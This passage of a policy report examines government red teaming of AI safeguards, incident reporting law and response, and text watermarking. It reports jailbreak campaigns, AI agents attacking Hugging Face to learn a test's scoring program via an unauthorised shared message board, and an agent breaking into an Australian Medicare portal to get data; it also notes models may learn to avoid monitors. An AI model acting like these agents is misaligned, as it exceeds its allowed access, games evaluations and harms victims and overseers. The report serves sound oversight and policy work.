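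That is real progress, but the institute didn't name the two systems. If different companies made them, the increase may be partly because one company took more care. The institute also chose biology, one of the areas that developers defend best. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that jailbreaks took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off its filters, and the developer can't repair a copy already on someone else's computer.

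The GPT-5.5 jailbreak took six hours of expert work in a cyber test, so at least one developer's cyber safeguards had become about as hard to defeat as the best biological safeguards of the year before. UK AISI later found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol as well, according to the trade publication Forkast. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher rate shows that Astra resists those attacks better, but not how long an expert would need to find a new one.

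Expert hours are easy to understand, and a minister can see that 7 hours is better than 10 minutes. They are also easy to misread:

- Each figure comes from a single search, and testers can be lucky. A second team might have taken 2 hours or 20.
- The testers get better with practice. If a new model takes them as long as the last one did, its safeguards may have improved a good deal.
- Their special access shortens the search. A novice would take far longer, as UK AISI's staff point out.
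- An expert may spend an hour setting up software that then runs all weekend. The hour says little about the cost of the attack, so testers should also report the computing time and the number of attempts.

The figure also leaves out the risk of getting caught. By the end of UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that the company would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished. An attack that takes 7 hours is much less of a threat if the attacker loses the account in the first hour, although a determined attacker can open another.

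UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it has tested, so nobody should expect safeguards to stop all misuse. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* argues that they can still give defenders time to prepare. As AI gets cheaper, more people will be able to build a model with any given dangerous ability, but strong safeguards on today's best models can delay the point at which that ability becomes cheap and widely available.

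### Flaws that developers fixed

Government testers and developers have made several results public.

| Date | Testers and product | What they found | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–August 2025 | UK AISI; ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | More than a dozen weaknesses in biological safeguards | OpenAI fixed the product, changed how it enforces its rules and retrained some filters |
| July 2025 | CAISI; ChatGPT Agent | Two flaws that could give an attacker control of the agent's computer | OpenAI fixed them within one business day |
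| By September 2025 | UK AISI and CAISI; filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Several weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks | Anthropic patched some weaknesses and redesigned its safeguards in response to one jailbreak |
| April 2026 | UK AISI; GPT-5.5 | A universal jailbreak for cyber requests | OpenAI updated the safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final version |
| June 2026 | CAISI; Claude Fable 5 | Whether a new filter stopped a jailbreak that Amazon had reported | Anthropic added the filter, and CAISI approved it |

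These cases are good evidence that public teams find flaws that developers have missed. The redesign of Anthropic's safeguards is the most impressive because it dealt with a whole class of attacks. Repeated contact seems to have helped. UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week while the testers attacked and the company made repairs, and Anthropic had daily contact with its government testers at critical times. A team that sees a model only once, shortly before its release, has no time for repeated rounds of testing and repair.

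Most of this evidence comes from the developers, who have good reasons to publicise flaws they fixed. The cases also don't show that the testers had to be civil servants. In the biological tests, OpenAI's policies defined what counted as misuse, and in the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI supplied the requests. A skilled private firm with the same access might have found the same flaws.

The Fable 5 case was different because the state could keep the model off the market. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. The order barred access by foreign nationals, even those living in the US. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

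Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor software weaknesses, all already known, and said that other public models could find them too.

Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the new safeguards before the government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the Miami Herald. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the filter also rejects harmless programming requests more often. Customers therefore lost the model for two weeks and got back a slightly less useful one because of a flaw whose severity the government and Anthropic disputed. A government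 that can suspend a product because of a jailbreak needs staff who can rate its severity and defend that rating to the company's engineers.

### What only a state can test

The claim that only a state can do some red teaming is strongest for nuclear weapons, because US law makes most information about their design secret. A developer's staff can't tell whether their model has revealed a real secret or made up something plausible, and they can't legally ask most of the people who know. A government scientist can read the model's answer and tell the developer to block it without explaining which part was correct.

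Anthropic has worked in this way with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after the US nuclear stockpile. Together they developed a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons, which Anthropic now uses on Claude. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that, according to early data, the filter works well on real conversations. The company planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agency's knowledge can therefore protect many products without leaving the government. But the favourable assessment of the filter is Anthropic's own, and outsiders cannot check it against the secret information.

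The claim is weaker for biology. Scientists have published much of the dangerous knowledge, and many of the people who understand it work at universities and companies. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote four scenarios involving new biological threats, with feedback from independent experts. It did not publish the scenarios but shared them with a few trusted outside groups, and this work led to six new test tasks. In early tests, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the most important prompts that red teamers used on these tasks. The work required biologists and secure handling, but apparently no state secrets.

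As with cyberattacks, a government may still have intelligence on who is trying to make a weapon and where they have failed, which would help it choose what to test.

### Competitions and independent researchers

Public competitions attract far more attackers than any government could employ. In the largest of 2025, which UK AISI supported, the security company Gray Swan invited people to attack 22 AI agents in 44 realistic situations. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report 1.8 million attempts. Only about one in 30 made an agent break its rules, but that still produced more than 60,000 working attacks.

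UK AISI used data from the competition to check whether more capable models are harder to attack. It found almost no relationship, with differences in capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in how well the models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. This finding is valuable for governments, and a few experts working on one model at a time would have had difficulty producing it.

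Anthropic describes competitions and expert teams as complementary. Programmes that pay the public for finding flaws produce many varied reports, while specialists are better at finding subtle flaws that require deep technical knowledge. Competitions are also a poor way to test the most dangerous subjects, because the organisers would be asking thousands of strangers to extract instructions for making weapons.

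Independent researchers can name the models they compare, whereas UK AISI has kept them anonymous. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to jailbreak four named models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were jailbroken, and the cheapest successful attack cost less than a hundredth of that amount. A minister or a corporate customer can use these results directly.

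UK AISI did find universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with FAR.AI's result, which only covers attacks up to a certain price. As a government team, UK AISI may have had more money, time or access. A buyer can conclude from the two results that GPT-5.6 Sol is expensive to attack but not secure against a well-equipped attacker.

Independent researchers take legal risks that government testers mostly avoid. Developers' terms of service usually forbid attempts to get round safeguards, so a developer can close a researcher's account or sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that companies should promise not to punish good-faith research. Since 2022, US Justice Department policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law. But companies can still sue, and it isn't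 clear that persuading a chatbot to explain a poison counts as security research. In Britain, collecting information useful to terrorists is a crime unless the person has a reasonable excuse. Academic research can be one, but a researcher who has extracted an anthrax recipe from a chatbot may not want to rely on that defence in court.

Reporting a flaw can also be harder than finding it. The established practice for ordinary software is that researchers tell the company privately, wait for the repair and then publish, and the flaw gets a public reference number called a CVE. OpenAI (2025) assigns these numbers to technical flaws that could compromise its systems or data. CAISI's discoveries in ChatGPT Agent fit that description, but a jailbreak that produces a weapon recipe doesn't obviously fit, since nobody has broken into a system.

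Publishing a jailbreak is also riskier than publishing a software flaw. The details of a software flaw are mostly harmless once users have installed the update, but a jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on a competitor's model. In September 2025, UK AISI and the NCSC examined how far software security routines could work for AI safeguards. A public team could receive reports from researchers and warn every company whose model has the same weakness, which a single developer can't do.

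### Is red teaming for show?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) made the best-known criticism of AI red teaming in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They surveyed published research and recent industry exercises, and found that people used the term for very different activities. The purpose was often vague, and teams differed in what they tested, who did the testing, what resources they had and what happened to the results. They accepted that red teaming could be valuable, but argued that treating it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". They listed questions that organisers should answer before and after a campaign.

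A company could hire friendly testers, give them two days with the public product, and truthfully announce that experts had tested the model. Most readers would not know how limited the testing had been.

Some guidance has appeared since. UK AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025 and followed them in May with a worked example of how a developer could use test results to argue that its safeguards are good enough. In October 2026 it set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers need most urgently. The EU AI Act goes further with a binding requirement for adversarial testing, but it doesn't set a minimum number of hours or specify who must do the testing.

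Reporting has also improved. The GPT-5.5 system card says who tested the cyber safeguards, how many hours the successful attack took, what it achieved and that UK AISI couldn't check the final version. Readers can see that the campaign was serious but incomplete, which is a good answer to much of the 2024 criticism. But because OpenAI supplied the cyber requests, the usual doubt about developers choosing their own tests still applies.

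The choice of attacks matters just as much. A November 2026 UK AISI case study of systems that watch AI agents for bad behaviour found that the way testers select attacks can make these monitors look more reliable than they are. Even with guidance to use strong attacks, someone must be able to recognise weak ones.

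## What incident reporting and response require of a government

Some failures will get past every test, so a government needs to be able to learn from incident reports and to respond while an incident is happening. Learning from reports means receiving them, picking out the urgent ones, finding the cause and warning anyone else who has the same weakness. Responding means stopping the damage, saving the evidence and getting several organisations to work together. Ten good analysts with a web form could handle the reports during office hours, but they would be little use if an AI agent got into a hospital's network early on a Sunday morning.

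The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a US government workshop, warns against assuming that a duty to report can replace the capacity to respond. The forum's members are developers, who have an interest in light reporting duties, but events in Australia in 2026 support the warning.

### What developers have to report

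The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents. The EU law sets no fixed deadline, but the code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, does. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | What developers must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
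| EU code of practice (signatories only) | The same, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches that involve the model | As above | First report within 2 days (critical infrastructure), 5 days (cybersecurity), 10 days (death) or 15 days (other harm); updates at least every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents: death or injury from stolen or altered model files or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Office of Emergency Services; police or another safety agency if lives are in danger | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
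| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The American laws mostly apply only after someone gets hurt. In California, an agent that escaped its developer's control and stole a company's customer records would usually not be covered. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first, and officials who want to check it need somebody who understands how models behave in training.

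California's deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, and the EU code's start when the developer learns that its model was involved. A developer that monitors its models badly therefore gets more time than a careful one. Lawmakers could deal with this by requiring good monitoring as well as prompt reports.

The Frontier Model Forum also warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. A company that reports on the first day may name the wrong cause, and officials may then warn the wrong people. But an early report can still help, because a hospital under attack can disconnect its computers without knowing the cause. The EU code therefore asks for a short first report and fuller ones later. Officials then have to track each company's corrections and pass them on to everyone who received the original warning.

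A law can also miss incidents if it covers only products on the market. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes compulsory reporting for deployed AI systems. But the two best-known incidents of 2026, at Hugging Face and at an Australian government portal, involved agents in internal training or evaluation.

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to report near misses. The Eurasia Review opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues for a common international record of them. Each entry would give the AI agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and what effects followed. Investigators in different countries could then learn from each other, as long as they all recorded events in the same way.

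### The American key practices of October 2026

US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized act that endangers the secrecy, accuracy or availability of information or a computer system, or one that breaks their security rules. That describes a thief who breaks into a developer's servers, but an AI agent can do damage without breaking into anything. Suppose a company asks an agent to compare the prices of office chairs and the agent buys 400 of them. It used an account it was allowed to use, and every computer still works normally.

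NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) distinguishes control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information. NSA is the US electronic intelligence agency, and CISA is the civilian agency for cyber defence. The paper's examples of control incidents include agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or spend money without authority. An event can be both, as when an agent hacks another company while trying to finish its task.

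The agent's action must also be uninstructed, which rules out cases where it obeys an instruction that a criminal hid in a web page. This distinction helps in finding the right repair, but the victim usually can't make it, because a tricked agent may look identical in the victim's server logs to one that acted on its own. Only the developer's records show what the agent had read and how it reasoned. A public agency should therefore accept reports before anyone knows which kind of incident occurred.

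The ten practices follow the usual stages of handling a cyberattack. The right-hand column lists what is new for AI agents, drawing on the agencies' text and a law firm's summary in the National Law Review.

| Stage | Practices | Additions for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build organisational and staff readiness. | Expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up; limit communication between agents |
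| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors. | Read the agent's reasoning as well as network traffic; stop agents from interfering with the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down undesired activity. | Save the model's files and the actions it tried but could not complete; pause similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting. | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it |
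| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. | Explain why the agent acted as it did, as well as which systems it entered |

Recovery is harder with a model than with an ordinary server, which engineers can rebuild from a clean copy. A model in training may have learned from the incident. If it earned a high score by breaking into a website, the training may have made it more likely to do so again. If engineers then penalise it each time a monitor catches it, it may learn to avoid the monitor. The agencies advise developers to design a recovery that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. An inspector would need experience of training models to check this.

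The practices are voluntary. After making any legally required reports, developers can send details of control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and to a new centre at NSA. According to the National Law Review piece, courts and insurers are likely to use the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, so a company that ignores them may have to explain why.

NIST Internal Report 8621 describes a workshop that the agency held in May 2026. More than 400 people took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). MeriTalk reports that they warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. Participants wanted to be able to see what deployed systems are doing, and to know in advance which company is responsible for which part of a response. They also pointed out that investigators need records of prompts and answers, which may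 contain users' private medical or financial information.

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of workshop slides, divides AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. NIST is considering the same division for its main guide to incident response, with one part on cybersecurity and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. It has set no deadlines for this work. Until it finishes, a US agency will have good advice on restoring a website that an AI agent has damaged, but much less on how to deal with the agent.

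Parnes (2026), an executive at a company that sells security services to potential victims, argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed. His criticism is unfair if it means that the agencies forgot about victims, because they tell developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders. But the practices can't compel a developer to do any of this. They are also written for the people who run the agents, not for a small hospital that gets an unexpected email from an AI company and needs to know whom to call, which records to save and what to ask for.

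### The attack on Hugging Face

AI agents taking part in an OpenAI test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August. OpenAI then moved to contain the agents, a week after the attack had ended.

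On 26 August, the evaluation group METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, which found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Ordinary server logs could have shown that somebody broke into Hugging Face, but they could not have supported these findings. To count the agents and trace how they worked together, investigators need the contents of the message board and a record of every action each agent took. To connect an agent to a particular break-in, they need accurately timestamped network logs from both companies. They also need the agents' written reasoning to judge motives, although that reasoning may not fully explain why the agents acted.

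METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers. Hiding the answers more carefully to prevent another attack would therefore not have removed the main reason for this one.

OpenAI held most of this evidence. Outsiders could investigate because OpenAI had kept the records and given them access. A less cooperative developer could have refused access, or deleted the message board while shutting down the agents.

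The technical reports published on 26 August came from OpenAI and two private organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Governments got involved mainly to assign blame. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios. The Federal Trade Commission's broader investigation of AI companies had started before OpenAI disclosed the incident. Neither investigation can replace a technical team that arrives in the first few days and can order a company to preserve its records.

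### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for similar behaviour and found that one of its agents had got into an Australian government website in June. The agent was an experimental model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the agent's task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When it couldn't get some of the data, it found a way into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and copied non-public statistics and internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

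Emails that the government later gave to parliament show what happened next. The table's dates and times come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Australian Eastern time | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
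| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the cyber intelligence agency, and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

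(Several accounts date the break-in to 18 June, which was still the date in the US.)

Most of the delay came before anyone in Australia could act, because OpenAI took 54 days to find the break-in and another 29 to report it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks it is better to tell people early, even with partial information, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. OpenAI's regret over its slower approach is good evidence against the Frontier Model Forum's worry about short deadlines.

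A reporting deadline could have shortened the 29 days. Counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under New York's 72-hour limit, by 17 August under the EU code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, and by 27 August under California's 15-day limit. But the New York and California laws would probably not have applied, because nobody was hurt and an agent that gets round a website's blocks hasn't necessarily deceived its developer. The EU code fits this incident better, but lawyers could argue about whether it covers an unreleased experimental model.

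Even if those laws had applied, the report would have gone to officials in Sacramento, Albany or Brussels, who would still have had to tell the Australian government.

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government knew about the break-in for the first 54 days, so a reporting deadline would not have shortened that period. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would examine why the government's systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A government needs to watch its own networks, since it can't count on a foreign company to find and admit every intrusion.

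The government then added nine days to the delay. Services Australia has a cyber security centre that works around the clock, but OpenAI's email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI deserves part of the blame for using that address. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived, so the company knew how to reach senior officials.

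After confirming the flaw, Services Australia's staff rated the incident "low" in impact. By the usual standards of cybersecurity they were probably right, because the portal was old and held no personal records. But this may have been the first time an AI agent had hacked a government website on its own initiative, so telling the AI Safety Institute was far more urgent than protecting the portal's statistics. When a ministerial adviser asked on 19 September whether the agency had contacted the institute, the head of cybersecurity said it had not, because his team had concentrated on the cyber incident.

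A severity scale for AI incidents should score the agent's behaviour separately from the damage. The American key practices tell developers to set severity scores but leave the details for future work.

The early findings may also have been too reassuring. In September, Marles said that the agents' contacts with three other Australian sites appeared entirely normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. One of the sites belonged to the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the state's premier has said an OpenAI agent accessed one of the bureau's research databases. Marles and the premier may have been describing different events. Kwon said that new monitoring had allowed OpenAI to notify the state government of improper access within 48 hours.

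### What Australia decided

A government review of the incident made 18 recommendations, and Albanese accepted them all on 10 November 2026. The government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would make companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A new regulator would test models independently and impose penalties. The review had asked the government only to consider compulsory reporting with a deadline. The length of the deadline was still unclear in November.

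The review also recommended giving agencies better basic defences and connecting fewer government systems to the internet. These steps would help against human hackers too, and they don't depend on a developer's honesty. The review called for the AI Safety Institute to work out what capacity it needs for research and evaluation.

Officials are also considering a crime of failing to prevent harmful conduct by a model. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation of the Medicare break-in because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government's procedures should therefore state who contacts the police and when.

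Australia's record suggests that a deadline alone won't be enough. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. The agency took at least 50 days to report 71% of them. Most of these cases involved criminals who tricked customers into giving away their details, so they aren't directly comparable with the Medicare break-in. But the law already gave the agency 30 days to assess a suspected breach, and its own auditors found in 2023 that it was missing that deadline.

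### The people a government needs

Each delay in the Medicare case shows a job that somebody should have been doing.

**Duty officers** read the first report, decide how urgent it is and alert the right people. They need one well-publicised address and telephone number, so that a developer in California knows where to report. Staffing one post around the clock takes five or six people, because a week has 168 hours and somebody with a 37-hour contract works about 31 hours a week on average after leave, sickness and training. Constant cover may be worth the expense even if the post is quiet for weeks. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that attackers now exploit a newly found software flaw in about 10 hours. If he is right, an email left unread for 36 hours can be read too late. An existing cyber operations centre could take on the work if its staff had training in AI incidents.

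**Forensic analysts** establish what the agent did to the victim's computers. They copy disks, collect network logs and check whether the intruder left a way back in. Services Australia's analysts had to confirm that OpenAI's account was complete, and they needed penetration testers, who are hired to break into systems, to reproduce the flaw. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for "fly-away kits", sets of equipment that responders can take to a victim's site.

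**Model specialists** read the agent's records to find out what it was asked to do, what it read and where it went wrong. Governments can't hire enough of them to read everything. Shortly before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for signs of misaligned behaviour, using some 7,000 specialised chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. It was using its own AI models to help with the review. A public team could check a sample of the results and ask for a second search with another company's model, because related models may miss the same things. The American key practices recommend cross-checks by people and by models from a different family.

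These specialists also have to advise on containment. A forensic analyst might want to leave a compromised server running to see what the intruder does next, but that could be reckless if hundreds of AI agents are sharing what they learn. Shutting everything down at once may destroy evidence that exists only in a computer's memory. Somebody has to decide quickly which to do, ideally under rules agreed beforehand.

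**Lawyers** order companies to preserve evidence, work out which reporting laws apply and protect private information in users' prompts. They also negotiate over publicity. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to announce the breach without mutual agreement. That was reasonable while his team was still repairing the portal, but such an agreement could also delay a warning to other agencies with the same flaw. The law should let officials warn those agencies confidentially in the meantime.

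**Liaison officers** keep in contact with developers, police and the national computer emergency response teams that handle cyberattacks in most countries. ASD contacted OpenAI's Australian staff on 16 September, and the next day it helped arrange a call with the security team in San Francisco for five days later. A liaison officer with the security team's telephone number might have spoken to them that evening. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about its agents' behaviour, so in a large incident dozens of governments may want to speak to the same few engineers. They would do better to agree which of them will ask the questions and share the answers.

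Most of these people, apart from the duty officers, can do other work between incidents. Model specialists could come from a testing institute, where reading agents' records is already part of the job. This arrangement works only if their managers let them drop an evaluation when an incident starts.

Exercises show whether these people can work together. CISA ran its first AI exercise in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Virginia, with more than 50 experts from government and industry. A second exercise tested a draft playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. But the first exercise covered incidents that endanger the AI system, its information or other systems that it runs, SecurityWeek reports, so it was less useful preparation for attacks carried out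 by a chatbot. A government could now base an exercise on the Medicare case by sending a vague email to a public inbox at 2.42am and timing how long it takes to reach somebody who can act on it.

### Lessons from air-accident investigation

Air-accident investigators have spent decades learning from rare, complicated failures in products that private companies build. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but doesn't regulate airlines or fine anyone. It recommends changes, and the aviation regulator decides whether to require them. This separation lets the board criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer.

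The board invites manufacturers and airlines to contribute engineers, because they know the aircraft best, but it excludes lawyers and insurers. Its own staff lead the investigation and write the conclusions. An AI investigation could use OpenAI's engineers in the same way without putting OpenAI in charge.

Aircraft must also carry flight recorders that survive a crash. The closest equivalent for AI would be tamper-resistant logs of each agent's actions, which the October practices recommend but can't require. Without a legal duty to keep such logs, a developer may delete them before an investigator arrives.

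The idea of copying the NTSB predates the current incidents. In 2021, Harvard's Belfer Center held a workshop on a similar body for cyberattacks. The US government created a Cyber Safety Review Board the following year, but it could not compel evidence, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. Australia's 2024 cyber security bill provided for a Cyber Incident Review Board, according to Computer Weekly's *Australia bolsters cyber defences with security bill*.

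Aviation also protects people who report their own mistakes. US law prevents lawyers from using the NTSB's conclusions about a crash as evidence in lawsuits for damages. For lesser events, pilots and other staff can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA runs the programme because pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the regulator that could take away their licences. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the regulator normally waives the penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

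Removing names from incident reports would do little to protect AI developers, because there are so few of them. A report about 1,200 agents that attacked a website during a hacking test would identify the company anyway. AI developers therefore need legal limits on how officials can use a report. Australia's 2024 bill includes "limited use" rules for information that companies volunteer about serious cyber incidents. The law firm Ashurst warned that these rules won't necessarily prevent a criminal investigation, and a company's lawyers may still advise it to say as little as possible.

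Too much protection would let a company escape responsibility by reporting its own failures. A reasonable compromise would stop officials from using a report filed on time as evidence against the company, but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. A company that reported late, or left out something it knew, would lose the protection. Australia expects to give some protection from penalties to companies that report on time, but it also plans a regulator that can impose large fines, and it may create a new crime. If that regulator also receives the reports, developers will have much the same reason to stay silent that pilots had. Sending the reports to the AI Safety Institute first would help, if the institute could pass on urgent warnings within an hour.

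## Whether a regulator can check that AI content is marked

Officials usually learn of an incident inside an AI company only if the company tells them. Rules on marking AI-made content should be easier to enforce when officials can read the mark themselves, because they can ask a chatbot for a picture, download it and check. Some marks, though, can be read only with software or a secret key that the developer controls.

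### Three ways to mark content

The best-known format for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. An image generator that uses the format calculates a hash for each picture, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the file. It puts the hash in a record of how and when it made the picture, then signs the record with a private digital key. Anyone can check the signature with free software.

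A regulator can therefore read this mark without the developer's help, but it is the easiest mark to lose. A screenshot is a new file with no record, and social media sites often discard the record when they process an upload. The signature also proves only who signed the record, so it is still valid if a dishonest company signs one that describes an AI picture as a photograph.

For pictures, sound and video, developers can put a watermark in the content itself. Google's SynthID changes pixels or sound frequencies too slightly for people to notice. According to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), such a mark can survive cropping, resizing, compression and screenshots. But to check for a watermark, an official needs the right detector for each company's system.

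Plain text can't carry metadata, because the metadata is lost when somebody copies the words into an email. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words themselves. A model can often continue a sentence in several equally good ways, and a secret key biases its choice towards certain words. The text reads normally, but software with the key can detect the watermark by counting how often the favoured words appear.

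| Method | Where the mark is | Who can read it | What often destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata (C2PA) | In a record attached to the file | Anyone with free software | Screenshots; websites that discard the record |
| Watermark in images, sound or video (SynthID) | In the pixels or sound | People with access to the matching detector | Attack software; remaking the content with another AI model |
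| Text watermark | In the choice of words | People with the key, or access to a detector that has it | Paraphrasing; translation |

### The arithmetic of a text watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, set out a simple method. Before the model picks each word, software uses the previous word and a secret rule to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then slightly raises the model's scores for the green words. If several words would fit, the model becomes more likely to choose a green one. If only one makes sense, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the model writes it whatever its colour. (Strictly, the lists contain tokens, which can be parts of words.)

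Someone who doesn't know the lists will use green words about as often as chance predicts. The detector measures how far a text exceeds that number:

z = (G − gT) ÷ √(T × g × (1 − g))

Here, T is the number of words in the text, G is the number of green ones, and g is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Suppose a text has 200 words and a quarter of the vocabulary is green. A human writer would use about 50 green words. If the text contains 80, z is 4.9, which is very strong evidence of the watermark. If somebody then rewords the text and leaves only 62 green words, z falls to 1.96. About one human text in 40 would score that high by chance, so the score is too weak to show that the text was watermarked.

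The threshold for a positive result determines how many human texts the detector wrongly flags as AI-generated. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use z = 4 as an example, which in a 200-word text means at least 75 green words. By the usual formula, about 3 in 100,000 human texts score higher than that. A website that scanned ten million human texts would wrongly flag about 320 of them.

The true number would probably be higher. The formula uses a bell curve, which understates how often a count lands this far above its average. If each word in a 200-word text has an independent 25% chance of being green, an exact calculation gives about 600 false alarms in ten million. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also reports that z-scores produce more false alarms than expected. Repetition raises the number further. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that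 repeats the full name 30 times gets 30 green words from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

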